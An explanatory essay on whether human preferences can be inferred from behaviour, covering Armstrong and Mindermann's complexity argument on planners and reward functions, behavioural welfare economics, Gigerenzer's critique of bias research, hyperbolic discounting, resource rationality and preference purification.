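When theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually choose the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. The short essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could refute this theory without also refuting general relativity, but scientists can reject it using Occam's razor. Even without that rule, little would go wrong, because an engineer could use either theory to make the same predictions. Rival explanations of the smoker also make the same predictions, but a system acting on them would buy cigarettes in one case and throw them away in the other.

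Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list will print it. The argument uses six operations that a programmer could write very briefly:

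- run a planner on a reward function to get a policy;
- turn a policy into the indifferent planner that always returns it;
- turn a policy into a reward function that pays 1 for following it and 0 for anything else;
- attach the zero reward function to a planner;
- attach the greedy planner to a reward function;
- put a minus sign in front of both planner and reward function.

Now take the simplest compatible pair (*p*, *R*), whatever it is. Running *p* on *R* gives the policy π, and two more operations turn π into the indifferent pair, (*p*<sub>π</sub>, 0). If these steps lengthen the program by at most *c* bits, then

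$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + c$$

and no compatible pair is more than *c* bits simpler than the indifferent one. Similar steps lead to the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. The minus signs lead from any pair to its negative, so those two also differ by at most *c* bits. Armstrong and Mindermann proved all this for any programming language in which *c* is small, which they call a reasonable language.

In Conjecture 9, they propose that the sensible pair, the one that matches human judgements about when people act rationally, is more complex than the degenerate ones. They give three arguments for this but do not prove it.

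A sensible pair contains a huge amount of detail about biases. For example, Dan Ariely and colleagues found that the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, an effect known as anchoring. A sensible pair must include the size of this effect for each person and each product, and the effect seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine.

By itself, this shows only that the sensible pair is complex. Human behaviour is complex too, and the shortest program that reproduces the smoker's behaviour might simulate desires and a flawed way of pursuing them. That program would then already contain the sensible pair. To rule this out, the argument must assume that the details about biases are hard to compute from the policy. The same NIPS reviewer called this a strong assumption, but found the explanation in the authors' reply convincing.

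The argument from disagreement bears on that assumption. American and Indian subjects explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagree about which of the Allais choices are rational. Some change their minds after hearing an argument. If two judges know the same behaviour and reach different verdicts, the verdicts reflect the judge as well as the person judged. This seems right for contested cases like Allais's, but the argument is weaker where nearly everyone agrees, for instance that anchoring on a social security number is a mistake.

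Finally, Armstrong and Mindermann note that people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule that extracts values from behaviour. This is weak evidence, since astronomers could once have said the same about the motion of the planets. The conjecture is plausible but unproved. Even if it is false, the sensible pair and its negative still differ in complexity by at most *c* bits.

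### Attempts to rescue simplicity

Complexity depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that their result fails in such a language, but the designer would need to know the sensible pair already.

Even among ordinary languages, the choice of language can affect which theory starts out more probable. A common rule halves a theory's initial probability for each extra bit of length. If the minus signs add ten bits, the theory that the smoker wants to quit starts out about a thousand times as probable as its negated version. In a language built around penalties instead of rewards, the negated version could start out more probable. Enough data will usually outweigh such differences when theories make different predictions, but compatible pairs always make the same predictions,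 so data cannot change their relative odds.

Armstrong and Mindermann also considered measures that add the running time, or its logarithm, to the length of the program. The indifferent pair does just as well on these measures, since it takes hardly longer to run than π itself. The greedy pair is slow, because its planner has to run π once for every available action to find out which one is rewarded. But it also does well if its planner may read the reward function's source code, because the planner can then detect that the code merely wraps π and run π directly. The proof of this is only a sketch.

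Restricting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function also fails, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function and the greedy pair has about the simplest planner. Requiring the planner and reward function to be similarly complex excludes all three standard degenerate pairs, but not a pair that combines them by using the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the rest.

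An observer could instead watch the smoker in many environments and require one planner and one reward function to explain all the behaviour. This rules out some bad explanations. For example, if the reward for smoking in a certain bar is fixed, a greedy planner will make the same choice there whatever happens next, so it cannot explain a smoker who stops when the bar introduces fines. But adding environments never rules out the negated pair, because −*p* and −*R* predict exactly the same behaviour as *p* and *R* in every environment.

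### Earlier versions in AI safety and economics

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described the difficulty in 2015 as the "easy goal inference problem". The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a table of what the person would do after any series of observations. The problem is "easy" only because it assumes no shortage of data or computing power, and Christiano considered it wide open.

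To do better than the person it learns from, a system needs a way to identify which parts of their behaviour to discard. Making the model more accurate, which is how engineers usually improve one, doesn't identify those parts. This is why Christiano wrote that the model of human error is "the main affair". A simple error model may be good enough for driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational, but it probably isn't for designing a city.

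In *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2008), Douglas Bernheim found the same freedom in economic theories of choice. A typical theory contains one or more motives, a ranking of the options for each motive, and a process that turns the rankings into a choice. Economists who assume a particular process can often recover the rankings from choices, but a different process would give different rankings. As with the negated pair, someone who allowed "masochistic" processes, which select the worst option, could reverse the rankings in any theory and still explain the same choices.

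Bernheim's main example is less contrived. Many people weigh the future in a way that economists describe with two numbers, β and δ (this β is unrelated to the one in the Boltzmann formula). Pleasure or harm today counts in full, and anything *t* years away has the weight βδ<sup>*t*</sup>. Suppose β is 0.5 and δ is 0.9, and a cigarette brings pleasure worth 10 now and some harm in three years. The harm has a weight of 0.5 × 0.9³, or about 0.36. The smoker has the cigarette if the harm is 20, which counts as 7.3, and abstains if it is 40, which counts as 14.6.

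On one reading, the person's real weights are 0.9, 0.9² and so on, and an irrational pull towards the present distorts them. A harm of 20 should then have counted as 14.6, so smoking was a mistake. On another reading, the real weights are 0.45, 0.45² and so on, and irrational anxiety makes the person give the distant future too much weight. A harm of 40 should then have counted as only 3.6, so abstaining was a mistake. On a third reading, a far-sighted planner and a short-sighted doer within the person bargain over each choice, and β measures the planner's bargaining power.

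Bernheim lists six readings that predict the same choices but differ in what would make the person better off. An economist therefore cannot justify choosing one over another by showing that it has survived every test, because the others have too.

Even perfectly consistent choices can fail to show what a person values. Bernheim imagines someone who always splits a sum of money equally with a partner, purely to avoid guilt. This person might be happier if somebody else imposed an unequal split in their favour. But if an economist offered to have that split imposed, accepting would also make them feel guilty, so they would refuse, and none of their choices would reveal that they would have welcomed the money.

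Comparing many people helps a little. If everyone makes decisions by the same kind of process, a theory that fails for some people is probably wrong for the rest. Bernheim doubts this premise because brain scans show different people using different regions for the same decision. Comparing people also can't distinguish between theories that differ only in which part they label "preference", because those theories fit everyone equally well.

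### How people read each other

People nevertheless judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. A friend who watches the smoker wince and light up may see at once that the smoker would rather not smoke. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to the friend as well. If people judge correctly, they must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour. On this view, their success is evidence that good assumptions exist, and a machine might be able to use them too.

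In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) considers how many of these assumptions a programmer would have to supply. In an optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples are enough, such as "anchoring is a bias" and "people are at least weakly rational". The system can then use these to interpret psychology papers, novels and encyclopedias and learn the rest from them.

Without a rule for interpreting what people say or write, their words are just more behaviour. If a smoker says "I wish I could quit", an observer who assumes the smoker is always rational can dismiss it as empty talk, like a dishonest politician's speech. Armstrong notes that the problem remains even if the observer also knows every other human's policy.

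In the pessimistic scenario, the labelled examples don't generalise because biases and preferences don't form two distinct groups. Armstrong argues that anchoring has nearly the same form as a taste. A high number and a good flavour can both raise what someone will pay for chocolate, but we call only the first effect a bias. A system might then classify the labelled examples correctly but misclassify new ones. It could try to copy people's ability to interpret others, but it would first have to separate that ability from everything else in the brain, which is the same kind of problem.

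Which scenario is closer to the truth is an empirical question. The theorem rules out learning with no assumptions, but it doesn't determine how many assumptions a system needs.

### Whether the missing assumption is a fact about minds

If people's shared assumptions work, the simplest explanation may be that they are true. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they encode beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational. But whether people are likely to value their health is a question of fact. A psychologist could say the smoker's wants seem undetermined only because the observer refuses to look at anything but behaviour.

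Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, make the philosophical case for this reply. They defend mentalism, the view that preferences are mental states as real as electrons, against the behaviourist view that a preference is just a pattern of choice. They argue that scientists normally accept that the things their best theories refer to exist, unless they have independent reasons to doubt those theories. The best theories of decision-making refer to beliefs and preferences, so economists should accept that these exist too.

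On this view, a theory can be about something other than the evidence used to support it. Archaeologists, for example, use the pots and pans they dig up to develop theories about how people lived. Economists could likewise use choices to draw conclusions about minds. They can also use evidence other than choices, such as interviews, physiological measurements and brain scans, as it becomes available.

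Dietrich and List apply this to a version of Sen's dinner guest, who always avoids the largest apple on offer. She might be following a rule of politeness, seeking approval, or ranking each apple according to the others offered with it. All three accounts fit her choices but attribute different thoughts to her. If she honestly explained herself, we would expect a different answer under each account, and perhaps different choices elsewhere. One account may be more correct than the others even though her choices don't distinguish them.

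Some of this evidence is less helpful against Armstrong and Mindermann's argument than it appears, because their observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, including what they would say in an interview. The negated pair fits all of that too. Evidence from inside the head could tell the observer more, because different processes could produce identical behaviour in two people. Armstrong and Mindermann grant this in an appendix about a poker player who may want either to win money or to flatter her opponent.

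Mentalism also makes the theorem less alarming. Dietrich and List hold that a state is a preference partly because it motivates action. A state that reliably drives the smoker away from cigarettes is therefore an aversion to them, not a desire for them. This rules out the negated pair. It also rules out the indifferent pair, provided that something in the smoker's mind really does prompt the smoking. Both exclusions depend on what "preference" means and on how the smoker's mind works, and neither requires an opinion about whether anyone should smoke.

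*Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* disputes whether such definitions add anything, arguing that hypotheses about the roles of mental states reduce to hypotheses about which inputs lead to which outputs. If the inputs and outputs are those of the whole person, the policy already specifies them, so the definitions tell the observer nothing beyond the policy that the theorem starts from. A mentalist could answer that the roles also include effects within the mind, such as a craving directing attention. Psychologists can study these effects separately from what the person finally does.

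Suppose the mentalist is right, and psychologists find both a craving that arises when the smoker sees a packet and a resolve that forms when the smoker thinks about next year. The smoker lit the cigarette because of the craving and paid for the course because of the resolve, so both states motivate action and meet the definition. Someone still has to decide which of them is the smoker's preference, or whether both are.

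Bernheim doubts that any further evidence could separate preferences from biases. Psychologists can identify motivations and neuroscientists can locate the brain systems behind them, but neither finding determines which motivations are preferences. For example, brain scans show that immediate and delayed payoffs activate different regions, but economists can accept the same scan and interpret it differently. One who believes in present bias will call the activity in the region for immediate payoffs temptation, one who believes in future bias will call the activity in the region for delayed payoffs anxiety, and a third will see two selves.

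A mentalist might respond that scientists often define terms without moralising. Biologists choose a definition of "species" because it is useful for explaining things, and psychologists could decide to call a state a preference if it explains more of a person's behaviour than other candidate states do. What the smoker prefers would then be a matter of fact. But if the craving explains more than the resolve, then by this definition the smoker prefers to smoke, and paying for the course was the mistake. Someone could accept that finding and still want the shopping system to serve the resolve, even if psychologists don't call it a preference.

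The objection therefore succeeds against part of Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion, because some of the assumptions they call normative are ordinary claims about minds that research can support or refute. But a definition chosen for its explanatory value does not by itself give a system a reason to serve the state it identifies. Dietrich and List do not suggest that it does, since they defend mentalism for economics as a science of what people do and set questions of welfare aside.

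The smoker's motives might also not divide neatly into a craving and a resolve. Bernheim notes that someone who chooses by following a checklist can satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference without pursuing any coherent objective. Christiano thought that advances in cognitive science were more likely to show that the question "wasn't well defined" than to answer it. In that case, nobody could discover the smoker's reward function, and a system that needed one would have to construct it.

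How much normative judgement an observer needs depends on the case. If the smoker pays the course fee twice because the web page froze, the second payment serves neither the craving nor the resolve. Once a psychologist has established what the smoker believed, almost everyone would agree that the payment was a mistake. Lighting up among friends is harder to classify without a standard of rationality, because it satisfies the craving but goes against the resolve.

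## How the standard of rationality decides what counts as a bias

Gigerenzer (2018), in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, defines a bias as a systematic gap between people's judgements and a true value or a norm. If people guess the height of a tower, a researcher can check their guesses by measuring it. There is no true value to check against when someone lights a cigarette among friends, so the researcher has to choose a norm, and that choice determines whether smoking counts as an error. It is an error if the norm is a long life, but it may not be if the norm is getting the most enjoyment from the evening.

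### Gigerenzer's "bias bias"

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that behavioural economists take their norms from logic and statistics without checking whether those norms fit the problem people are solving. He calls the result the "bias bias", a tendency to see systematic biases where there is only random error or no verifiable error.

One of his examples concerns coin tosses. Most people think a fair coin is more likely to produce heads, heads, tails (HHT) than three heads in a row (HHH). The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky treated this as a fallacy, because each string has a one in eight chance of coming up in three tosses. Gigerenzer agrees about three tosses. But suppose someone tosses the coin four times and looks for each string anywhere in the result. Of the 16 equally likely sequences, four contain HHT and only three contain HHH:

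- HHT appears in HHTH, HHTT, HHHT and THHT.
- HHH appears in HHHH, HHHT and THHH.

The gap grows with longer strings. In 20 tosses, the chance of seeing HHHT at least once is about 75 percent, against about 50 percent for HHHH. People usually watch random events in long runs, so Gigerenzer concludes that their intuition suits their experience. His calculation shows that the intuition is correct for one question, but it doesn't show that people had that question in mind, and someone who applies the intuition to exactly three tosses is still wrong.

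His second example has better evidence about what people had in mind. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Programme A would save 200 people, while B had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Most people chose A. When the researchers described the same programmes by the number of deaths, so that 400 people would die under A, most chose B. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people avoid risk when outcomes sound like gains and seek it when they sound like losses.

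Gigerenzer noticed that the descriptions of B were complete but those of A were not. A listener could reasonably take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. If that explains the effect, adding "and 400 people will not be saved" should remove it, whereas Kahneman and Tversky's theory predicts no change. Several teams ran this experiment, and the effect disappeared.

Gigerenzer (2024) recounts in *The rationality wars* that Kahneman and Tversky, replying to his criticisms in 1996, accused him of "normative agnosticism" and insisted that the flaw was in people's minds, not in the norms. The accusation has some force, because if researchers drop a norm whenever people break it, nobody can ever be wrong. The philosophers Samuels, Stich and Bishop tried to reconcile the two sides by suggesting that they disagreed only about how far people fall short of the norms. Gigerenzer answered that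 they disagreed about what the norms should be.

His own norm, *ecological rationality*, judges a way of thinking by how well it works in the environment where people use it. His review with Arkes and Hertwig found no evidence of real money pumps, and little or no evidence that people who break the rules of logic and consistency have lower incomes, poorer health, less happiness or shorter lives. He acknowledges that this lack of evidence is not evidence that breaking the rules is harmless.

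Using this list of costs also means choosing a benchmark. The smoker is making a mistake by the standard of health and lifespan, however consistently they choose to smoke. Someone who would trade a few years of life for evenings with friends could object to that benchmark just as Gigerenzer objects to the economists'.

### Oliver's "error error"

Oliver (2024), in *On choice inconsistency*, accepts that people are often systematically inconsistent but denies that this shows they have made errors. He traces the word "error" to how economists changed their theory in the early twentieth century. They gave up trying to measure utility and left each person free to decide what it consisted of, but still assumed that people ought to maximise it, which requires ranking options the same way in every context.

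From the 1950s onwards, experimenters found that context changes people's choices in systematic ways. Most behavioural economists kept the requirement that choices not depend on context as a standard for how people ought to choose, rather than dropping it, and treated departures from it as people's mistakes. Oliver calls this the "error error".

One of Oliver's examples is the *preference reversal*. People choosing between a bet with a likely small prize and one with an unlikely large prize tend to take the likely one, but when they price each bet separately, they tend to price the unlikely one higher. These answers contradict each other only if each bet has one fixed value to the person. Oliver suggests that people focus on the size of the prize when naming a price and become more cautious when comparing the bets side by side, and he sees no obvious error in either.

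He says the same about pensioners who wish they had saved more. Economists often blame the younger self for caring too much about the present. But a 70-year-old may have forgotten what the money meant at 25, just as the 25-year-old failed to imagine being 70.

One of Oliver's arguments is weak because confusion can cause preference reversals that consistently go in one direction. He reasons that reversals caused by confusion would go in both directions equally often, so their regular direction implies that people intend them. But someone who finds pricing difficult may focus on the largest number in the description and overprice the unlikely bet every time. Oliver allows for this possibility in a footnote, but says it would need evidence.

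He does recognise some errors. A British shop that orders shoes without realising that the manufacturer uses American sizes has misunderstood what it is buying. He would also let governments regulate some forms of manipulation, such as when a shopkeeper puts full-price biscuits next to discounted ones to make the discount look better. He says that customers influenced by such a comparison have made no obvious error, but he objects to the trick because it leads them to act against their "unmanipulated preferences".

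But if the same biscuits had ended up side by side by accident, the same customers would have bought them for the same reasons. So they have an unmanipulated preference in both cases or in neither. Oliver's rule may be fair for shopkeepers, but an observer can't use it to work out which purchases show what the customers want.

### A hundred dollars today or a hundred and ten tomorrow

Choices over time show how far evidence can settle such a dispute. The usual benchmark in economics is *exponential discounting*, in which each day of delay reduces the value of a reward by the same proportion. An exponential discounter who prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow must also prefer $100 in 30 days to $110 in 31 days.

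Suppose Ida is a hyperbolic discounter who multiplies the value of a reward *d* days away by 1/(1 + *d*). She makes these choices:

| Offer | Value of $100 to Ida | Value of $110 to Ida | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 today or $110 tomorrow | 100 | 110/2 = 55 | $100 |
| $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days | 100/31 = 3.23 | 110/32 = 3.44 | $110 |

By the economists' benchmark, she is biased. But Dan makes the same choices for a different reason. He doesn't mind waiting, but he worries that the offer may vanish because the person making it dies, goes bankrupt or forgets. He assumes this could happen at any time, at a constant rate λ called the *hazard rate*. If he knew λ, the chance of the offer surviving for *d* days would be *e*<sup>−λ*d*</sup>, and he would discount exponentially.

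Dan does not know λ. He considers every positive value possible and gives each a probability density of *e*<sup>−λ</sup>, an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 per day. To find the chance that he will be paid, he averages over all these values:

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda d}\,e^{-\lambda}\,d\lambda = \int_0^\infty e^{-(1+d)\lambda}\,d\lambda = \frac{1}{1+d}$$

This is exactly Ida's discount curve. The evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou published the result in 1998, and *Hyperbolic discounting* (Said, 2018) explains it plainly. On the first day, Ida and Dan will give the same answers for any sums and dates. Ida's answers break the economists' rule about time, while Dan's follow from the ordinary rules of probability.

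Now suppose 30 days pass and both offers still stand. Ida can have $100 immediately or $110 tomorrow. The $110 is worth 55 to her, so she takes the $100. If someone had asked her every day, she would have switched to the $100 on day 22.

Dan has learned something in the meantime. If the hazard rate were high, the offer would probably have vanished by now. By Bayes' rule, he multiplies his original density by *e*<sup>−30λ</sup>, the chance of the offer lasting 30 days at each rate, and rescales the result to 31*e*<sup>−31λ</sup>. His average estimate of the hazard rate has fallen from 1 to 1/31, and the chance of the offer surviving another day is

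$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda}\,31e^{-31\lambda}\,d\lambda = \frac{31}{32} \approx 0.969$$

Tomorrow's $110 is therefore worth about $106.6 to him, and he waits.

An experimenter can tell Ida and Dan apart only by following the same offer over time. If a stranger made Dan a new offer on day 30, his original doubts would apply and he would take $100 on the spot, just like Ida. Some well-known evidence therefore can't distinguish them. Said describes the psychologist George Ainslie's finding that many people prefer $50 now to $100 in six months, but not $50 in three months to $100 in nine. Someone like Dan could give both answers and never change his mind, so the answers don't show that these people would change their minds once three months had passed, as is usually inferred.

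Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, point out that researchers use "hyperbolic discounting" for both the difference between two separate choices and the change of mind about a single one. *The anatomy of choice* warns that fitting a discount rate to behaviour can't reveal which beliefs produced that behaviour. A system learning from people's choices that mistook Dan for Ida would try to get him his money sooner, instead of giving him the guarantee he wants.

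### When people do change their minds

Dasgupta and Maskin borrow an example in which someone chooses in February between seven hours of tax paperwork on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. The example supposes that most people would choose 1 April and then put the job off as the date approached. Sozou's explanation predicts the opposite. Someone like Dan might hope in February that the job would disappear, perhaps because a relative offered to do it. By late March, that hope would have faded, and he would be more determined to finish early.

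So if people do put the job off, Sozou's kind of doubt isn't the reason. But Dasgupta and Maskin show that a different kind of uncertainty can make a change of mind rational. They imagine a blackbird that can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, while crows may strip both. The blackberries are more nourishing but will probably ripen later, although either fruit could ripen early. At first, the chance that the blackberries will ripen early makes them worth waiting for. As time passes and nothing ripens, that chance shrinks, and the blackberries lose more expected value than the raspberries because they are more nourishing. Eventually the bird may do better by switching to the raspberries. Switching isn't a mistake, and the bird would have had no reason to prevent it in advance.

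This explanation can also be tested by removing any chance of an early reward. In experiments that did so, many pigeons that had chosen a larger, later portion of food still switched to a smaller, earlier one. After many rounds, a large share of the pigeons that often switched learned to peck a key that removed the option to switch. Dasgupta and Maskin infer that the birds have an urge that serves them well in typical conditions but misleads them in the laboratory.

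Evidence can therefore rule out innocent explanations one by one. Suppose it rules out all of them for Ida, who trusts the offer and knows the money can't come early. For three weeks she wanted the $110, and now she wants the $100. Anyone who calls taking the $100 a mistake is siding with her earlier preference, and Oliver's question about the pensioner applies to Ida too.

Dan can be criticised too. He starts out believing that the offer has only an even chance of lasting until tomorrow, which would be far too pessimistic if a reliable university laboratory were paying. Bayes' rule specifies how he should revise his beliefs but not what they should be at the start. If we judge him by how accurate those starting beliefs are, Dan may be the biased one.

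### Resource rationality

Dan does his integrals for free, but real people have limited time, memory and attention. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose a benchmark that takes these limits into account. A way of thinking is *resource-rational* if it makes the best possible use of limited computation. In simplified notation, the best mental procedure *h*\* for a brain *B* in an environment *E* is

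$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in H_B}\Big(\mathbb{E}[u(\text{result}) \mid h, E, B] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(h)]\Big)$$

Here *H*<sub>*B*</sub> is the set of procedures the brain can carry out, *u* is the value of the resulting decision, and the cost is whatever else the person could have done with the same time and attention. Lieder and Griffiths think evolution and learning have already done most of the optimisation, leaving people with simple rules that usually come close to the best solution without solving the equation.

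Suppose a shopper signs the first acceptable phone contract, although an hour comparing contracts would have saved $10. Signing at once was the best decision if the shopper's hour is worth $15, but a mistake if it is worth $5.

Even when choosing the more expensive contract was the best decision, the shopper did not prefer that contract. The choice saved the effort of comparing contracts, and a system that could compare them for the shopper should choose the cheaper one. A system that learns values from behaviour must therefore separate the effort of thinking from the value of the outcome, even when the person has made no error.

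*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) notes that proposals in AI alignment have begun to use resource rationality. In one such proposal, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reason that a system that can attribute any error to people may learn the wrong biases, so they suggest favouring errors that limited resources would explain. For example, habits save the effort of planning, and people may overestimate extreme events because they can imagine only a few possibilities and focus on the important ones.

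Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also link people's preferences to what they would do if they were more thoughtful, reflective and informed. The limits explain the smoker's habit, but what the smoker wants depends on what they would do without those limits. This adds a second benchmark, which a smoker who is content with the habit could reject. Lieder and Griffiths, by contrast, offer resource rationality as a "methodological device" for building models of thought, not as a new standard for judging people.

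### How much the costs can excuse

In a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths' article, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus object that "in the limit, the claim is meaningless", because the brain's structure constrains everything it does. For example, any shortcut the shopper takes becomes optimal if the modeller assigns a high enough value to the shopper's time.

A modeller can also choose the environment in which to judge people's reasoning. People asked whether New York or Rome is further south may reason from the climate and answer Rome with too much confidence. Gigerenzer and his colleagues found that this kind of overconfidence disappeared when they drew questions at random from a defined set, such as all the large cities in a region. Reasoning from climate works well for most pairs of cities but badly in a quiz full of exceptions, so whether it counts as a bias depends on which of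 these the modeller treats as the relevant environment.

Lieder and Griffiths note that earlier rational models let the modeller adjust up to three things: prior beliefs, the data and the utility function. Their approach adds the computations available to the person and the resources each one uses. A modeller who could adjust all five after seeing the behaviour could make almost any behaviour look optimal, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can find a planner to fit any reward function.

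*On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) discusses Lieder and Griffiths alongside new work by Zhu and Griffiths (2026), and explains that the same trade-off between accuracy and effort can produce either a rule of thumb or a muted response to new evidence, depending on how the modeller represents effort. The paper itself examines whether any efficient procedure could meet the standard benchmark. If none could, falling short of it would be poor evidence of a fault in the person.

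Defenders of resource rationality restrict the modeller's freedom in several ways. Lieder and Griffiths set out five steps:

1. Define the problem the mind is solving.
2. Specify which mental operations are available and what they cost.
3. Work out the procedure that best balances accuracy against cost.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
5. Revise the assumptions and repeat, or stop if they are already realistic enough.

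The modeller can make excuses for people's behaviour at the last step, so the analysis needs a rule for when to stop. It can end once the modeller has made a reasonable attempt to represent people's limits using the available evidence, even if their behaviour still departs from the predictions. Those departures then count as evidence that people are not fully resource-rational.

In one kind of experiment, people watch moving dots and decide whether more are going left or right, earning points for correct answers over a series of trials. Researchers can calculate how much evidence a person should gather before answering to earn the most points per second. People gather more than that, so by this benchmark they decide too slowly, even though psychologists often complain that people decide too quickly.

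A modeller also needs to estimate the costs from evidence other than the choice in dispute. In another commentary, Cvetomir Dimov argues that measuring them is the main obstacle, because even a simple task uses most of the mind at once. He recommends taking them from ACT-R, a computer model of the whole mind that researchers have applied to hundreds of tasks, including driving and language learning. A modeller who has already estimated a memory limit from other tasks can't freely change it to excuse a bad bet. Lieder and Griffiths agree that such models should develop alongside their own approach, and they welcome limits on the constraints a modeller may assume.

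Davis and Marcus doubt that any such limits will explain parachutists who forget to pull the ripcord or people who die taking selfies. Lieder and Griffiths reply that they are offering a method for studying the mind, not claiming that it is resource-rational. That answers the objection, but it also means that a departure from a model doesn't by itself show a bias, since the person may have made a mistake or the modeller may have left out one of the person's limits.

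Better measurements of cost would help to decide between these explanations, but they would not supply the value *u* of the result, which the equation also needs. In the dots experiment, the researchers set that value by awarding points, but nobody sets it for the smoker. To work out whether lighting up without thinking about it was a good use of limited attention, a modeller must first know how much the smoker values the cigarette and how much the smoker values quitting.

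## Correcting choices to recover true preferences, and the objections

Welfare economists judge policies by whether they leave people better off. Traditionally they measured this by people's choices, assuming that each person's choices fit a single ranking. Experiments have undermined that assumption, so many economists now try to remove the mistakes from people's choices and rely on the preferences that remain. They first have to decide which influences on a choice are mistakes.

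### What moves people and what matters to them

Suppose Joe is choosing between cream cake and fruit in a cafeteria. A property of the cake is *motivating* if it affects what Joe chooses, and *relevant* if it affects how good the choice is for him. The taste is probably both. The cake's effect on his arteries may be relevant even if it doesn't influence his choice. Motivating properties that aren't relevant, perhaps including the cake's place at the front of the counter, make up the *frame*, which economists also call the context.

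Experiments can reveal which properties affect Joe's choices, but the economist decides which ones are relevant, and Joe might not agree. For example, an economist might think that voters should care whether a candidate has supporters inflate his visibility on social media. A voter who regards this as ordinary campaigning would disagree.

For each frame γ, write *x* *C*<sub>γ</sub> *y* if Joe chooses *x* over *y* in that frame, and *x* ≻<sub>γ</sub> *y* if *x* is better for him there. Economists rely on three principles to get from the first to the second:

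- *Normative individualism* ties Joe's good to his choices. Option *x* can be better for him than *y* only if he would choose *x* over *y* in at least one frame, and it must be better if he would choose it in every frame.
- *Normative context-independence* requires ≻<sub>γ</sub> to be the same in every frame.
- *Consumer sovereignty* requires ≻<sub>γ</sub> to match *C*<sub>γ</sub>, so whatever Joe chooses in a frame is better for him in that frame.

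If Joe's choices never varied with the frame, the first principle would imply the other two, and economists could accept all three. Suppose instead that he takes whichever food is in front. Consumer sovereignty then implies that cake is better for him when cake is in front and fruit is better when fruit is in front, but context-independence requires the same food to be better both times. Individualism doesn't resolve the conflict, because Joe chooses each food in some frame.

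An economist therefore has to give up either sovereignty or context-independence. Giving up sovereignty allows the economist to say that Joe makes a mistake in one of the frames, though nothing so far indicates which. If the economist gives up context-independence instead, rearranging the counter changes what is good for Joe. Robert Sugden accepts that preferences vary with context and evaluates people's opportunities rather than how well off their choices make them.

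An economist can also give up both principles. Kahneman proposed recording people's pleasure and pain from moment to moment and adding them up, regardless of what they chose. But the economist has to supply the rule for adding, and Kahneman later suggested that how people remember their lives might matter more.

Combining Joe's choices across frames is like counting votes, with one ranking for each frame instead of one for each voter. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into a single complete and transitive one while meeting three conditions: it respects unanimity, it compares any two options using only how the voters rank those two, and it never lets one voter dictate the result. Economists who want a complete ranking for Joe often give up the third condition and use only his choices from one frame, such as the one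 in which he is calm and attentive. This is less troubling than dictatorship in politics, since ignoring what Joe chose while drunk wrongs nobody, but they still need a reason for picking that frame.

### What the disease problem leaves open

Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem shows how hard it can be to find such a reason. Among the 152 people who read how many patients each programme would save, 72 percent chose the certain programme over the gamble. Among the 155 who read how many would die, only 22 percent did.

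Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. The results show an inconsistency only if the two groups were alike. In that case, at least 50 percent of people would choose the certain programme in the first version and the gamble in the second, because a smaller share could not produce the gap. The figures don't identify these people. A system that reversed every gamble chosen in the second version would also overrule the 6 to 28 percent of people who would gamble under either description.

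If the wording is irrelevant, people who switch are making a mistake in one version or the other. They may be too cautious when they read about lives saved or too bold when they read about deaths, and the percentages are consistent with both. But the wording may have been relevant, if Gigerenzer is right that the two versions gave people different information about the programmes.

The same gap appears in an experiment with coffee mugs by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler. Students who received a mug and could sell it back valued it at a median of $7.12. Students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12, although both groups could leave with the same things. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, agree that the difference seems irrational, but point out that we can't tell from this whether the first price was too high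 or the second too low.

### How economists purify preferences

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein ask what people would choose if they made no mistakes. They are known for promoting *nudges*, changes in presentation that steer people without removing any options. In their main example, a cafeteria director has to decide which food to put at the front. She can't give customers what they would choose on their own, because their choices depend on how she arranges the counter.

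Thaler and Sunstein want to make people "better off, as judged by themselves". Their standard is what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this approach *preference purification*, which means reconstructing the preferences a person would have acted on if they had made no errors of reasoning.

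Correcting choices is sometimes easy. Households often fail to pick the cheapest supplier of identical energy because the tariffs are complicated. Infante and colleagues accept that this is a mistake, because the prices give an objective ranking of the tariffs. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin likewise compare the beliefs implied by people's bets with the actual frequencies of events, and work out what those people would have chosen with accurate beliefs. Neither method has an obvious equivalent for Joe's choice between cake and fruit, because there is no external figure to compare it with.

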